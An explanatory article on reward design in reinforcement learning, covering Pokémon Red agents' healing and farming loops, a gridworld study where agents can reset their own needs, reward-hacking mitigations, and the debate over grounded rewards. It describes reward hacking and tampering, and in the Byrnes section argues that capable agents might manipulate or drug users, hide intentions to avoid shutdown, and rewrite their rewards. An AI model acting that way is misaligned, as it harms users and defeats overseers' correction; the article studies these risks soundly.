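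The baseline agents with Squirtle reached Cerulean City about as often without the heal reward as with it, but beat Misty much less often. The 27% figure for Misty is uncertain, with a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points across the five runs. Other differences are clearer. Without the reward, these agents completed 43 events per episode instead of 52, and their strongest Pokémon averaged level 23 instead of 28. Agents without the reward did not complete Bill's quest at a measurable rate in any of the five groups. With it, agents in the two Squirtle groups and the Charmander group completed the quest in 11% to 19% of episodes.

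Without the heal reward, the baseline agents almost stopped visiting Pokémon Centers, making 0.04 visits per episode instead of 19. They still blacked out between nine and ten times per episode, about as often as with the reward, but they returned to Pallet Town every time because they had no Pokémon Center to continue from. Pleines and colleagues say performance generally fell because the agents then had to walk all the way back. The heal reward had therefore also taught the agents to save their progress, although no part of the reward was for doing so.

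All these agents could still see their hitpoints, so they had the information they needed to decide when to heal. Healing would have helped them in later battles, but they hardly ever did it without a direct reward, probably because the benefit came too late. A Pokémon Center visit saves a long walk only if the party faints afterwards, perhaps thousands of steps later, and the discount factor reduces rewards that far away to almost nothing.

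The choice of the first Pokémon shows how strong this effect is. Agents given the choice consistently took Charmander, although Squirtle is the best choice against Brock, because reaching Squirtle takes one more action and reaching Bulbasaur takes two more. Delaying an event reward of 2 by one step reduces its discounted value by 0.006. This loss is larger than the value of beating Brock at the moment of choosing, which is only about 0.0002 because the reward of 2 for that victory comes more than 3,000 steps later.

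Pleines and colleagues never removed hitpoints and levels from the agents' input, so their experiments do not measure how much seeing these numbers helped. An agent that could not see them might have healed at worse moments, even with the reward.

### Training without the level reward

Removing the level reward had a milder effect. The agents averaged 4.6 of the seven milestones, the best result of any group, compared with 4.2 for the baseline. They beat Misty slightly more often (31% against 27%) and completed Bill's quest in 32% of episodes instead of 11%. However, each group had only five runs, and the 4.6 average had a standard deviation of 0.7 across runs, so the lead over the baseline could be due to chance. Pleines and colleagues reported each group's results at its best point during training, which favors groups whose results fluctuate more.

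The level reward clearly increased the size of the party. The baseline agents carried 3.5 Pokémon on average, compared with 1.6 for agents without the level reward and 2.1 for human players. The agents therefore caught Pokémon partly because of the reward, as Pleines and colleagues had intended, but the experiment produced no evidence that the extra Pokémon helped.

The level reward did not raise the strongest Pokémon's level, which averaged between 27 and 28 with or without it. Pleines and colleagues suggest that agents without the level reward concentrate on events. Most events early in the game are trainer battles, which give a lot of experience, so the party gains levels anyway. Under their formula, raising a lone Squirtle from level 6 to level 27 earns a total level reward of about 8.6. The baseline agents earned more than 100 from events, so the level reward was a small part of their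 total reward.

The heal reward also continued to reward new levels, because a Pokémon gains hitpoints when it gains a level. If a new level raises a healthy Pokémon's current and maximum hitpoints from 40 to 42, the heal reward is 2.5 × 2/42, or about 0.12. That is nearly as much as the 0.125 that the level reward gives for each level above the bend. Testing an agent with no incentive to gain levels would require removing the heal reward too.

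The reward for new places had a much larger effect than either reward for the Pokémon's condition. Agents without it visited only 35 places and completed no milestones. When it was ten times its usual size, agents explored almost constantly, avoided battles and menus to save steps, and beat Brock in 4% of episodes.

Results also varied widely between groups that should have been similar. Agents that chose Charmander for themselves beat Misty in 29% of episodes, while agents that started with Charmander did so in 2%. The first group began earlier in the story, but that hardly explains such a large gap. Small differences between other groups are therefore weak evidence.

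### When storing a Pokémon lowered the reward

Like the agents without a heal reward, an earlier agent avoided Pokémon Centers. Peter Whidden, a software engineer and one of Pleines's coauthors, described it in a video, *Training AI to Play Pokemon with Reinforcement Learning* (2023). The agent chose which buttons to press based on images of the screen, according to 80 Level's *AI Learns to Play Pokemon Red*. It had played more than 50,000 hours of the game, according to HyScaler's *AI Excels at Learning Pokémon Red in 50,000 Hours*.

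Whidden rewarded this agent for the sum of its party's levels. Pokémon Centers have a computer where the player can store Pokémon, which removes them from the party. In Whidden's account, the agent stored a Pokémon, which lowered the sum, and then avoided Pokémon Centers altogether. He called this part of the video "PC Trauma".

The reward and the way agents learn from it can explain such behavior without anything like a memory of a bad experience. Suppose that each level is worth 1 and the agent stores a level-8 Pokémon. It loses 8 at once, which may be far more than it usually gains or loses in one step. With the discount factor that Pleines and colleagues used later, the loss still counts as 7.8 ten steps earlier, when the agent was walking through the door. Training can therefore make the agent less likely both to store a Pokémon and to enter the building. If it stops entering, it no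 longer has the harmless visits that could correct its estimate of the reward that follows from entering.

Withdrawing the Pokémon would return the 8 points, so the agent would lose nothing overall, before discounting. But it would have to find the right menu entries by trial and error, and it has little chance to do that if it stays away from Pokémon Centers.

The obvious correction, ignoring losses, would create a new way to farm. A third option is to reward the total only when it exceeds its previous highest value in the episode. For a party whose levels add up to 20, including the level-8 Pokémon, the three designs give these rewards:

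| Event | Two-way | Gain-only | New highest total only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores the level-8 Pokémon | −8 | 0 | 0 |
| Takes it out again | +8 | +8 | 0 |
| Whole cycle | 0 | +8 | 0 |

With the third design, the agent cannot lose reward at the computer or earn any by using it repeatedly. This design works for levels because a designer wants the total to keep rising. It would not work for hitpoints, because an agent that starts at full health has already reached the highest value and would never earn reward for healing.

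Penalizing lost hitpoints would remove the net reward from the healing loop, but it could create a problem like the one at the computer. With the weights of Pleines and colleagues, a wild battle in which Squirtle loses 30% of its hitpoints would reduce the reward by 0.75, more than an early level adds. The agent might then learn to run from wild Pokémon. Henaff and colleagues suspected that a health reward had similarly discouraged a single policy from fighting in NetHack. A smaller heal reward might also have prevented the loop while still drawing the agent to Pokémon Centers, but Pleines and colleagues did not report trying either change.

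Whidden's explanation is plausible, but it rests on his observation of the agent, not on a comparison of several runs with and without the penalty. The later experiments suggest another possible cause, since agents without a heal reward hardly ever visited Pokémon Centers, and Pleines and colleagues did not attribute this to stored Pokémon. A convincing test would compare agents that lose reward for storing a Pokémon with agents that do not, while keeping the reward for healing the same.

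### Later agents for Pokémon Red

None of the agents that Pleines and colleagues trained reached the third gym. A small tree blocks the way, and the agent has to obtain an item called HM01, use it to teach a suitable Pokémon the move Cut, and then use Cut on the tree. Nothing earlier in the game requires these actions, and none of them changes a Pokémon's hitpoints or level. Pleines and colleagues concluded that the agent would need a further reward for taking them, but warned that each new reward might introduce a new loophole.

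David Rubinstein, another of the coauthors, later worked with colleagues on an agent that finished the whole game. The requirements they list in *The Environment* include beating eight gym leaders and teaching Pokémon the moves Cut, Strength and Surf. Scripts handled some parts of the game. The agent had also won with each script disabled in turn, but did not yet win reliably with all of them disabled.

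This team concentrated on giving the agent suitable conditions for gaining levels when it needed them, rather than on teaching it to fight well. *Pokémon Battling* explains that a party that keeps gaining levels, or can retry a trainer without limit, will eventually win in all but a few very unlikely situations. Repeated fighting, which the bend in the earlier level reward was meant to discourage, can therefore replace skill in battle, as long as the agent also has a reason to move on. In the healing loop, the agent kept fighting without gaining the levels that would have made the time worthwhile.

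*PokeRL* (Mudireddy and Patibandla, 2026) leaves hitpoints and levels out of its listed rewards. The software reads a Pokémon's hitpoints from the game's memory but does not pass them to the agent, which sees only the screen and a map of where it has been. Most of the reward comes from exploring. The agent earns 1 for moving to a new tile, 10 for reaching a new map and 20 for entering tall grass, where wild Pokémon live. It earns 50 for winning the first battle against a rival.

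This reward also led to farming in early experiments. Some agents paced between two tiles to collect small rewards for movement, and others pressed the same button over and over. Mudireddy and Patibandla therefore penalized repetition. An agent loses a little reward when it visits the same tile more than three times, and more after five visits. It also loses reward for repeating a pattern of actions or pressing one button several times in a row. Most of these penalties were between 0.02 and 0.2, because larger ones had at first made training collapse.

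The researchers compared 1,000 episodes from before they added the new penalties with 1,000 from after. They counted an episode as a loop if the agent visited one tile more than ten times or repeated action patterns more than 20 times. The share of loop episodes fell from 41.2% to 4.7%. Because the penalties applied to the same behavior they counted, the drop shows that the agents responded to the penalties, but not that the agents made more progress in the game.

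Small penalties may also fail to offset a larger reward. Mudireddy and Patibandla list a separate bonus of 5 for entering a map for the first time in an episode. If the reward of 10 applies every time the agent changes maps, walking up and down the stairs of the first house would earn far more than the penalties take away. Ending each episode when the agent completes its current task limits such loops only if the agent completes the task.

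The tasks were also much shorter than the one Pleines and colleagues set. Mudireddy and Patibandla trained agents separately to leave the house, reach the tall grass and beat the rival, with success rates of about 65%, 60% and 50% respectively. An agent has little need to manage its hitpoints between battles in such short tasks, so these results do not show whether it needs a heal reward on the long route to Cerulean City.

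## A gridworld agent that can reset its own needs

The Pokémon agents could gain reward from healing loops because losing hitpoints didn't reduce their reward. A homeostatic reward does subtract for losses, so an agent can never gain more reward from its needs than the drive it starts with. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested whether this limit keeps an agent working on its task when one of its actions sets all its needs to zero. Almost none of the agents with that action learned the task, although completing it would have earned them more reward.

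### Three needs and a reset action

Metoyer used two small mazes from MiniGrid, a collection of simple test environments. In DoorKey, an 8 by 8 grid, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, it has to pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. The task reward is 1 − 0.9t/T if the agent succeeds at step t, where T is the time limit, and zero if it fails.

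The agent sees a patch of 7 by 7 squares and the current levels of its three needs. In DoorKey, these events relieve them:

| Need | Event | Relief |
|---|---|---|
| Explore | Seeing a view that is new in this episode | 0.1 |
| Grasp | Picking up an object | 1 |
| Open | Unlocking, opening or closing the door | 1 |

Each need starts at 0.5 and grows by a fixed amount per step, but always stays between 0 and 1. The setpoint is zero, and the drive is the sum of the squared needs:

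D = h₁² + h₂² + h₃².

The reward from the needs is the fall in D, which Metoyer added to the task reward. Ignoring growth, the agent earns 0.25 for picking up the key for the first time, because this takes the grasp need from 0.5 to 0. It earns 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09 for the first new view. The agent therefore earns reward for steps that lead towards the goal.

The agent has seven actions, and the seventh normally does nothing in these mazes. In the tampering experiments, this action sets all three needs to zero. Using it on the first step earns the whole starting drive (3 × 0.25 = 0.75) as reward, without any progress in the maze.

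### Why completing the task earns more

An agent can earn at most 0.75, its starting drive, from its needs in one episode. This cap holds however the drive changes during the episode, even if the agent resets its needs a hundred times. An agent that fails receives no task reward, so it can earn at most 0.75 in total.

An agent can earn about twice as much by resetting once and then completing the task. The shortest solution to a typical DoorKey layout takes 17 steps, so with the reset this agent succeeds on step 18. Its task reward is 0.97, or 0.82 after discounting at Metoyer's γ of 0.99. If its needs grow slowly, it also keeps nearly all of the 0.75, for a total of more than 1.5.

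Metoyer calculated such totals for 200 layouts of each maze. At the growth rates used in the tampering experiments, the best route with one or two resets gave at least 1.46 in every layout, and the shortest route without a reset gave at least 1.18. Metoyer did these calculations after the experiments, and they assume that the agent knows the whole layout. The agents' limited view cannot explain their failure, however, because most agents without the reset action learned the task with the same view.

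### Results with and without the reset action

Metoyer trained the agents with PPO for 2 million steps per run. PPO changes the policy according to each action's advantage, which is how much more reward followed the action than the critic had predicted. With advantage normalization, a common setting, the program subtracts the batch's average from each advantage and divides the result by the batch's standard deviation. Typical advantages then have a size of about 1, whether they were originally 0.01 or 10.

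A run counted as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90% of episodes over the last tenth of training. The table shows how many of 20 runs did so. Growth does not affect agents trained on the task reward alone, so their DoorKey results appear twice:

| Maze | Growth per step | Normalization | Task reward only | Needs added | Needs and reset action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | On | 11 | 20 | 1 |
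| DoorKey | 1/160 | Off | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | On | 11 | 11 | 1 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | Off | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | On | 20 | 20 | 0 |

Agents with the reset action solved DoorKey in 2 of 80 runs in total, compared with 71 of 80 for agents without it. With normalization on, agents with the reset action also did worse in both mazes than agents with no needs. Needs helped a lot in DoorKey when they grew slowly, but only if the agent could not reset them.

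The benefit of the aid came mainly from rewarding the key and the door, which Metoyer had chosen because they lead to the goal. Needs did not have to grow back for the aid to work. Agents whose needs never grew back first solved DoorKey after a median of 283,000 steps, compared with 312,000 at a growth of 1/160. When Metoyer kept only the explore need, agents solved the task in 11 of 20 runs at a growth of 1/640 and in none at 1/160, while agents given a standard bonus for new views solved it in 17.

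In DoorKey, the agents with the reset action used it on 6% to 10% of steps when needs grew more slowly and 19% to 27% when they grew faster. Random choice among the seven actions would give 14%. Overall, the agents' choices stayed close to random. Median entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices, was 1.84 to 1.94 across the four settings, close to the maximum of 1.95 for seven actions. The agents picked up the key in 73% to 92% of episodes but opened the door in only 14% to 17%. Metoyer therefore describes the result as a failure to learn the task, in which the agents reset more often when needs grew faster, rather than as learning to tamper.

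When Metoyer replayed the trained DoorKey agents, they collected 0.69 to 0.72 from their needs after discounting, or 93% to 96% of the cap. A fully random agent, which Metoyer did not measure, would earn an estimated 0.69 (92% of the cap) at a growth rate of 1/160 if it relieved its needs only by resetting them. At 1/40, its needs would rise further between resets, so it would earn about 0.55 (74%). Training therefore added very little to the return from the needs at the slower rate, but more at the faster rate because the agents learned to reset their needs more often.

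### Possible reasons for the failure

The DoorKey agents with the reset action reached the goal at least once in 79 of 80 runs, and in half of the runs they did so within about 27,000 steps. In 77 of those 79 runs, the agent still failed at the end of training, and only 7 of these 77 agents had partly learned the task before their success declined. Most of the agents therefore reached the goal by chance and never learned to repeat it.

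Metoyer offers an explanation but did not test it. A nearly random agent already collects most of the cap, so it mainly uses the needs to learn when to press. Each press relieves the needs immediately, while the goal reward is rare. With normalization, the frequent relief also sets the scale for all advantages, which may weaken the effect of reaching the goal.

This last step cannot be the whole explanation, because the agents also failed with normalization off. They may also have failed partly because resetting the needs removes most of the reward for the key and the door. If the grasp need grows by 1/160 per step, it is about 0.06 ten steps after a reset, so picking up the key gives a reward of 0.004 instead of 0.25. The agent then has little to guide it except the task reward, and without normalization no agent learned DoorKey from the task reward alone. However, agents with only the task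 reward solved KeyCorridor in every run, so the loss of guidance does not explain the failure there.

PPO's bonus for random choices may also matter. This bonus keeps an agent exploring, and it has more influence when other rewards are small. Metoyer used the same bonus size throughout and considers it the most important untested setting.

The closest precedent that Metoyer cites is an experiment by Burda and colleagues, who rewarded agents for curiosity and let them change the channel on a noisy television. The television drastically slowed learning, although the agents sometimes still reached the goal. The curiosity reward, unlike needs, has no cap, so the experiment did not test whether a cap would keep agents working on the task.

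### Charging for each reset

Metoyer then subtracted a price from the reward for every reset, using DoorKey with a growth of 1/160 and normalization on. The last two columns give medians from the end of training:

| Price per reset | Runs solved | Steps spent resetting | Episode length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% | 635 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% | 627 |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% | 35 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% | 22 |

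Metoyer had expected agents to solve only 3 of 20 runs with a penalty of 0.1 per reset. The difference between penalties of 0.01 and 0.1 makes sense if the problem is that random behavior gets too much reward. A random agent resets its needs about 91 times in a full episode. After discounting, the penalties for those resets total about 0.14 at the lower setting and 1.4 at the higher one. The needs can contribute at most 0.75 in reward, so random behavior has a clearly negative return at the higher setting.

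Even a very small penalty per reset makes resetting not worthwhile for an agent that completes the task. In a simplified version of the maze, Metoyer calculated that the best policy never resets when the penalty is above 0.0114, because the key and the door relieve the needs anyway. At 0.01, the best policy resets once at the start and then reaches the goal. The PPO agents instead reset about 27 times per episode.

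The agent learned more slowly with a penalty of 0.1 for resetting than it did without a reset action. Its success rate, averaged over training, was 60% with the penalty and 90% without the action. A penalty also requires the designer to know which action tampers with the needs and to detect every use of it. A designer who can do that may be able to remove the action instead.

### Farming the key

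Agents without the reset action could still farm the grasp need by dropping the key and picking it up again. Metoyer counted a run as farming if the agent collected more than five such repeated rewards per episode and did not solve the task. In DoorKey with normalization on, farming became more common as the needs grew faster:

| Growth per step | Runs with farming |
|---|---|
| 1/160 | 0 of 20 |
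| 1/80 | 0 of 10 |
| 1/60 | 4 of 20 |
| 1/40 | 9 of 20 |
| 1/30 | 18 of 20 |
| 1/20 | 9 of 10 |

The farming did not increase the agents' total reward. Repeated pick-ups kept the grasp need low while the other two needs rose close to 1, so the drive rose from 0.75 to about 2. That gives an undiscounted return of about −1.25, close to the −1.54 to −1.27 that Metoyer measured at the fastest growth rate. The agents therefore failed to find the best policy here as well. In the Pokémon healing loop, by contrast, agents earned more reward the longer they continued.

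A single repeat can be useful when needs grow quickly. At a growth of 1/20, the shortest route to the goal earned no more than 0.75 in 35 of the 200 layouts. Dropping the key once on the way and picking it up again raised the lowest total to 0.97. This repeat was part of the best route Metoyer found in 199 layouts.

Farming also depended on advantage normalization. At a growth of 1/40, agents farmed in 27 of 60 runs with normalization and in none of 60 without it. Metoyer had not predicted this difference but found it again in new runs, where agents farmed in 9 of 20 with normalization and in none of 20 without it. Normalization can magnify the small advantage of picking up the key again, although the experiments did not isolate that mechanism. Metoyer does not recommend turning normalization off, because agents trained on the task reward alone needed it to learn DoorKey.

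Turning normalization off did not prevent farming when the reward had no cap. Metoyer replaced the needs with a fixed bonus that the agent received every time an event occurred, including repeats. The agents farmed in all 20 runs. They picked up the key about 297 times per episode and earned 77 from the bonus, while completing the task earns at most 1. A cap removes the incentive to farm, but it did not guarantee that PPO would find the better policy.

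In KeyCorridor, agents repeated pick-ups early in training and then stopped. The median peak rose from 8 pick-ups per episode at a growth of 1/160 to 28 at 1/20. By the end of training, the medians were between 1.0 and 1.7 pick-ups per episode, and the agents solved the task in every run. They may have stopped repeating pick-ups because KeyCorridor was the easier maze for them, but two mazes are too few to tell.

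### Failed predictions and reliability

Metoyer wrote down predictions before each of four rounds of experiments and grouped them into 23 hypotheses. Nine of these failed, including those about the penalty of 0.1 and the benefit of refilling needs. Metoyer had also expected farming to persist in KeyCorridor, and had expected more of the tampering agents to partly learn the task before losing it.

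Three other predictions about the causes of farming failed. A formula based on the growth rate, the discount factor and the weight of the needs did not predict how many agents would farm. With normalization off, larger rewards from the needs did not lead to farming. Metoyer suspected that agents farmed because they found the loop before the goal, and tested this by starting them in the goal room early in training. They still farmed in 10 of 20 runs, compared with 9 of 20 without this help.

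The remaining two predictions failed partly because of how Metoyer classified behavior. One was that normalization would make more agents reset their needs more than five times per episode, but every agent with the reset action did so in both conditions. A random agent easily passes that threshold in a 640-step episode. The other was that agents rewarded only once for each event would not farm. The original rule labeled all ten of these agents as farmers, although replays showed that they were prolonging the episode without repeating the events.

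The difference between 2 and 71 solved runs out of 80 is far too large to be chance, but it comes from a single-author preprint that tested two small mazes. Metoyer used only the PPO algorithm, and varied only normalization and, in one test, the discount factor. The software also missed every door event during the first episode in each of the 16 mazes that ran in parallel. This affected only a small part of training, but Metoyer did not repeat the experiments without the fault. The predictions for the last three of the four rounds have digital fingerprints, so readers can check that the files haven't changed since Metoyer recorded them, but the recorded times are Metoyer's own. The first round's predictions have no fingerprints.

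### A drug-like reward in Snake

An agent may also prefer a quick reward that reduces what it can earn later. Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018), in *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied this in Snake, a game in which a snake grows whenever it eats and dies if it hits a wall or itself. They added a "drug" fruit that gives more reward than an ordinary seed but makes the snake grow much faster. The board has 64 squares and the snake starts with a length of 4, so it can grow by at most 60:

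| Item | Reward | Growth | Most reward from 60 squares of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 20 | 1 | 1,200 |
| Weaker drug | 30 | 4 | 450 |
| Stronger drug | 120 | 8 | 900 |

An expert player would therefore eat only seeds. Behzadan and colleagues trained Q-learning agents in three versions of the game, with 20 runs each. In the baseline version, the drug gave no reward and caused no growth. One of the other versions used the weaker drug, and the other used the stronger one. Baseline agents scored highest. Agents in the other versions ate slightly more drugs than seeds, but the difference was not significant.

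These results are weak evidence of anything like addiction. The baseline game was easier because touching the drug there did not lengthen the snake. An agent that heads for whichever item is closer would probably also eat about as many drugs as seeds. For an agent that usually dies early, an immediate reward of 120 may be a better choice than the chance of several seeds. Behzadan and colleagues suggest that more exploration could correct the behavior.

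They also showed that an agent on this board is certain to prefer the drug if (k − 1)/γ > 60, where k is the ratio of the drug's reward to a seed's. They write that their third experiment satisfies this condition, but with k = 6 and γ = 0.9 the left side is only 5.6, and k would have to be above 55. The experiments do not test the condition, though an agent may still prefer the drug at lower values of k.

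The researchers based their work on a 2004 model by Redish, in which an addictive drug produces a learning signal that the brain cannot cancel by learning to expect the drug. The drug in Snake gives an ordinary reward that Q-learning can predict, so the experiments are closer to a choice between short-term and long-term reward than to Redish's account of cocaine.

### Correcting the added reward

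One remedy is to modify an added reward so that it doesn't change which policy is best for the task. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) introduced generalized reward matching to do this, extending potential-based shaping to more complicated rewards, such as exploration bonuses.

Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025) tested the correction in *Minding Motivation*, using PPO in five MiniGrid mazes, including the same DoorKey maze. Three bonuses rewarded agents for reaching rarely visited situations, for acting less predictably and for curiosity. They trained 10 agents for each combination of maze and bonus, with and without the correction.

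The results were mixed. In the 8-by-8 DoorKey maze, agents with corrected bonuses took longer to reach the maximum reward. In a 16-by-16 version, 6 out of 10 agents with the bonus for rare situations learned the task when the bonus was corrected, up from 4 without the correction. In a maze where the agent has to open two doors in order, all 10 agents with this bonus learned the task without the correction, but only 7 did with it.

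In a maze with four rooms, most bonuses seemed to distract the agents from the goal. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues measured how far each agent's movements differed from those of agents without a bonus, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 2 (completely different). The correction reduced this difference from 0.84 to 0.67 with the bonus for unpredictable actions, but increased it from 0.62 to 0.72 with the bonus for rare situations. In some mazes, the agents without a bonus had not found the best route, so a larger difference was not always worse.

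This correction would probably not have solved the problem with the reset action. Its guarantee concerns the best policy, which already completes the task in Metoyer's mazes. The agents failed to learn that policy. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues also conclude that such a guarantee may not help when training is short.

### Screening what the agent learns from

In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) instead try to prevent an agent from learning from suspicious rewards. Their agent first trains on data without any exploits and learns to predict the reward for each action. If a later reward differs from its prediction, the program trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with the new experience and one without it. Both copies then act, and the program scores them using the rewards the original agent predicts.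 If the copy trained on the new experience scores lower, the program discards that experience and restarts the episode.

In one gridworld, a switch makes pushing rocks earn 10 points instead of losing 1. The copy that learns from this reward pushes rocks and neglects the diamonds it is supposed to collect. The original agent has learned that rocks lose points, so this copy gets a lower score and the program discards the experience. If the scores are always within ε of true performance, the program provably rejects any experience that would make true performance more than 2ε worse.

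They tested the method on four gridworlds and three simulated robots, with 10 runs each. Ordinary agents exploited the flawed rewards, while agents with the screening performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward. But in five of the seven tasks, a simpler method matched that performance. It fixed the reward predictions after the initial training and had the agent learn from them instead of from the rewards it received. Screening had a clear advantage in a gridworld where a supervisor was not always present to punish the agent, because the fixed predictions were inaccurate there.

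The seventh task resembles a game in which the agent can falsify its hunger gauge. The agent waters tomatoes, but stepping on a bucket makes every tomato look watered. Screening prevented the exploit only when the program scored the copies with a model of the world that the bucket did not affect. In a game where the agent can falsify its readings, the designer would likewise need a reliable record of the agent's true condition.

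Screening made training on the simulated robots take 1.8 to 4.2 times as long. It also cannot correct an exploit that is already rewarded in the initial data. Random actions gave safe initial data for the robots because they rarely triggered the exploits. In Metoyer's mazes, a random agent would use the reset action about once every seven steps, so the initial data would have to come from a version of the mazes without that action. Opryshko and colleagues built their method for algorithms that learn from stored past experience, which PPO does not keep, so Metoyer's agents would also need a different learning algorithm to use it.

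## Bodily signals as rewards for general agents and language models

In a game, a designer can read hitpoints and hunger from counters. An assistant that plans a person's diet has no such counters of its own, but two proposals would extend this kind of reward to general-purpose AI. The reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton want agents to learn from measured quantities such as hunger and health. Roland Pihlakas and Joel Pyykkö want agents to have goals with setpoints, so that an agent with enough of something has no reason to seek more.

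### Silver and Sutton's grounded rewards

Developers train language models largely on human text and on people's judgments of the models' answers. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that this limits what agents can discover. An expert who rates a health plan before anyone has followed it can only guess at its effects, so an agent trained on such ratings cannot discover a plan that works better than experts expect. Silver and Sutton propose "grounded" rewards, which measure what happens after the agent acts. The signals they suggest include hunger, health metrics, and pleasure and pain, along with profit, exam results and energy consumption.

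In their examples, the bodily signals come from the user's body. A health assistant might receive a reward based on the user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity, and users could also report how tasty a cake was or how much a headache hurts. Unlike a Pokémon agent, which loses battles if it neglects its hitpoints, a health assistant loses only reward when its user sleeps badly.

An agent that pursues a single signal would not make a general assistant, so Silver and Sutton suggest a reward with two levels. At the lower level, a neural network reads the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs one number as the reward. If the user asks for help getting fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. At the upper level, the user's feedback trains this network to combine the signals better.

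Suppose the network at first gives 1 point per thousand steps and nothing for sleep. The agent wakes the user at five every morning for a walk, and the user complains. The network then shifts weight from steps to sleep, and the agent learns to let the user rest. Silver and Sutton consider this adaptability a safety benefit, because people could gradually correct a bad reward before it did great harm. They add that it does not guarantee perfect alignment with what people want.

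The proposal is a sketch and includes no experiment. It also leaves open whether to reward the level of a signal or changes in it, and whether the signals should have setpoints. Sleep, for example, has an optimal amount, so a reward that kept rising with hours slept would favor making the user oversleep.

### Byrnes's objection

Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that reinforcement learning could produce very capable agents, but objects that they would pursue the signals even against their users' wishes. An agent rewarded for steps on a wearable tracker can attach the tracker to a paint shaker, and one rewarded for the user's sleep can drug the user. An agent with five years to improve a user's Spanish score could bribe the examiner, or gather money and resources around the world in case they prove useful.

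Designers usually deal with such behavior by stopping the agent, changing the reward and training again, as Mudireddy and Patibandla did when their Pokémon agents paced between two tiles. Byrnes expects this to keep working for some time, but he thinks it will fail once an agent plans well enough to foresee the correction and avoid it. The agent might hide its intentions until nobody can switch it off.

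He thinks the second level of the reward does not solve this problem. However a network weights 100 measurements, the result is still a reward for measurements, and he argues that every such reward would lead a powerful agent to behave dangerously. If the user's feedback is the reward, the agent can gain by forcing or manipulating the user into giving good feedback.

Byrnes also describes a problem that could remain even with a good reward. Many agents choose plans using a learned estimate of future reward, which can be wrong in unfamiliar situations. The actual reward normally corrects the estimate after the agent acts, but that is too late if the plan was to rewrite the reward function.

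Silver suggested on a DeepMind podcast that an agent whose overall goal is human well-being would change course when people showed distress, though he said he did not claim to have the answers. Byrnes replies that an agent could suppress the signs of distress instead of addressing its causes. Sutton responded to Byrnes on X, and Byrnes replied. In a talk that Byrnes quotes, Sutton asked whether people's fear of AI systems that do not yet exist reveals more about the people than about the systems. Byrnes answers that researchers can reason about future agents from their algorithms, as Silver and Sutton do when they predict the agents' abilities.

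Part of the objection applies even to agents that cannot make elaborate plans. Silver and Sutton want agents to learn continuously for months or years, so the agents would experience the corrections. Suppose an agent earns 100 points a day with the tracker on a paint shaker, and 10 a day after the user complains and the network changes the reward. The agent loses 90 points a day because of the complaint, so trial and error can teach it to prevent complaints. It could do so by serving the user well, as Silver and Sutton intend, or by hiding the paint shaker. The outcome probably depends on which is easier and how carefully the user checks, but neither side reports an experiment on this.

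Byrnes's examples don't establish his claim that every reward of this kind would be dangerous, because each involves exploiting one simple reward. He thinks a safe reward function probably exists, although nobody knows how to write it. He also limits the argument to agents that learn mainly from reward. Today's language models get much of their behavior from imitating human text, and he takes their apparent kindness as some evidence that they are not just pretending.

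He considers one remedy, rewarding only short-term results such as the user's fitness over the next hour. The agent would have less reason to gather resources or take control, but it would also lose the ability to make long-term plans, one of the main attractions of Silver and Sutton's proposal.

### The safety argument for setpoints

Pihlakas and Pyykkö would instead change the form of the goal. Their paper *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (2024) introduces eight test environments for agents that have to keep needs within bounds, balance several goals and share resources. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, summarizes a separate post in which Pihlakas makes the safety argument.

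The argument is that an agent maximizing one quantity without limit always gains from having more of it, so it may sacrifice everything else. An agent with a setpoint, such as an animal, gains nothing by going beyond it, so it has less reason to take extreme actions and can attend to its other needs.

Byrnes's fitness example shows how much this helps. Suppose one reward gives 1 point per thousand registered steps, and another subtracts 1 point for every thousand steps above or below a target of 10,000:

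| The user's day | Steps registered | Reward per step | Reward with a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks a little | 6,000 | 6 | −4 |
| Walks as planned | 10,000 | 10 | 0 |
| Walks all day under threat | 40,000 | 40 | −30 |
| Stays in bed, tracker shaken all day | 100,000 | 100 | −90 |
| Stays in bed, tracker shaken briefly | 10,000 | 10 | 0 |

A setpoint limits how far the agent pushes a reading, but not how it does so. With the target, the agent no longer gains by forcing the user to walk all day, but it could still threaten a user who would otherwise walk only 6,000 steps. Briefly shaking the tracker also earns the same reward as a real walk, and may be easier than persuading someone to exercise.

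The argument also assumes that training produces an agent that maximizes its reward. Most of Metoyer's gridworld agents failed to do this under a capped reward, though their failure was not dangerous.

Wen (2025), responding to Silver and Sutton in *The Missing Reward*, recommends active inference as a way for agents to learn from experience without continuous human reward. In active inference, an agent acts to bring its observations closer to those it expects or prefers. The preferred observations work similarly to setpoints, so someone still has to choose them well.

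### When having enough does not last

An agent with a full stomach will get hungry again. If it uses 1 unit of food per step, it needs 1,000 units over 1,000 steps, so it has a reason to protect its food supply even when it is not hungry.

Suppose the agent loses 1 point for each step without food, and its supply has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending permanently at every step. Halving that risk saves the agent about 167 points in expected penalties with a discount factor of 0.999, but only 0.04 with a discount factor of 0.9. An agent that plans far ahead may therefore guard its food, look for a second source or resist anyone who might cut off the supply. The setpoint limits this agent's total loss to 1,000 points, but that may be a lot compared with the rest of its reward.

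Uncertainty about the current level gives the agent another reason to continue. If the drive is the squared deviation and the agent's estimate of its level has an error with a standard deviation of 3 units, the expected drive is 9 even when the estimate is exactly at the setpoint. Eating more would increase it, but averaging n independent readings reduces it to 9/n. This never reaches zero, so an agent that can measure at no penalty always gains from another reading.

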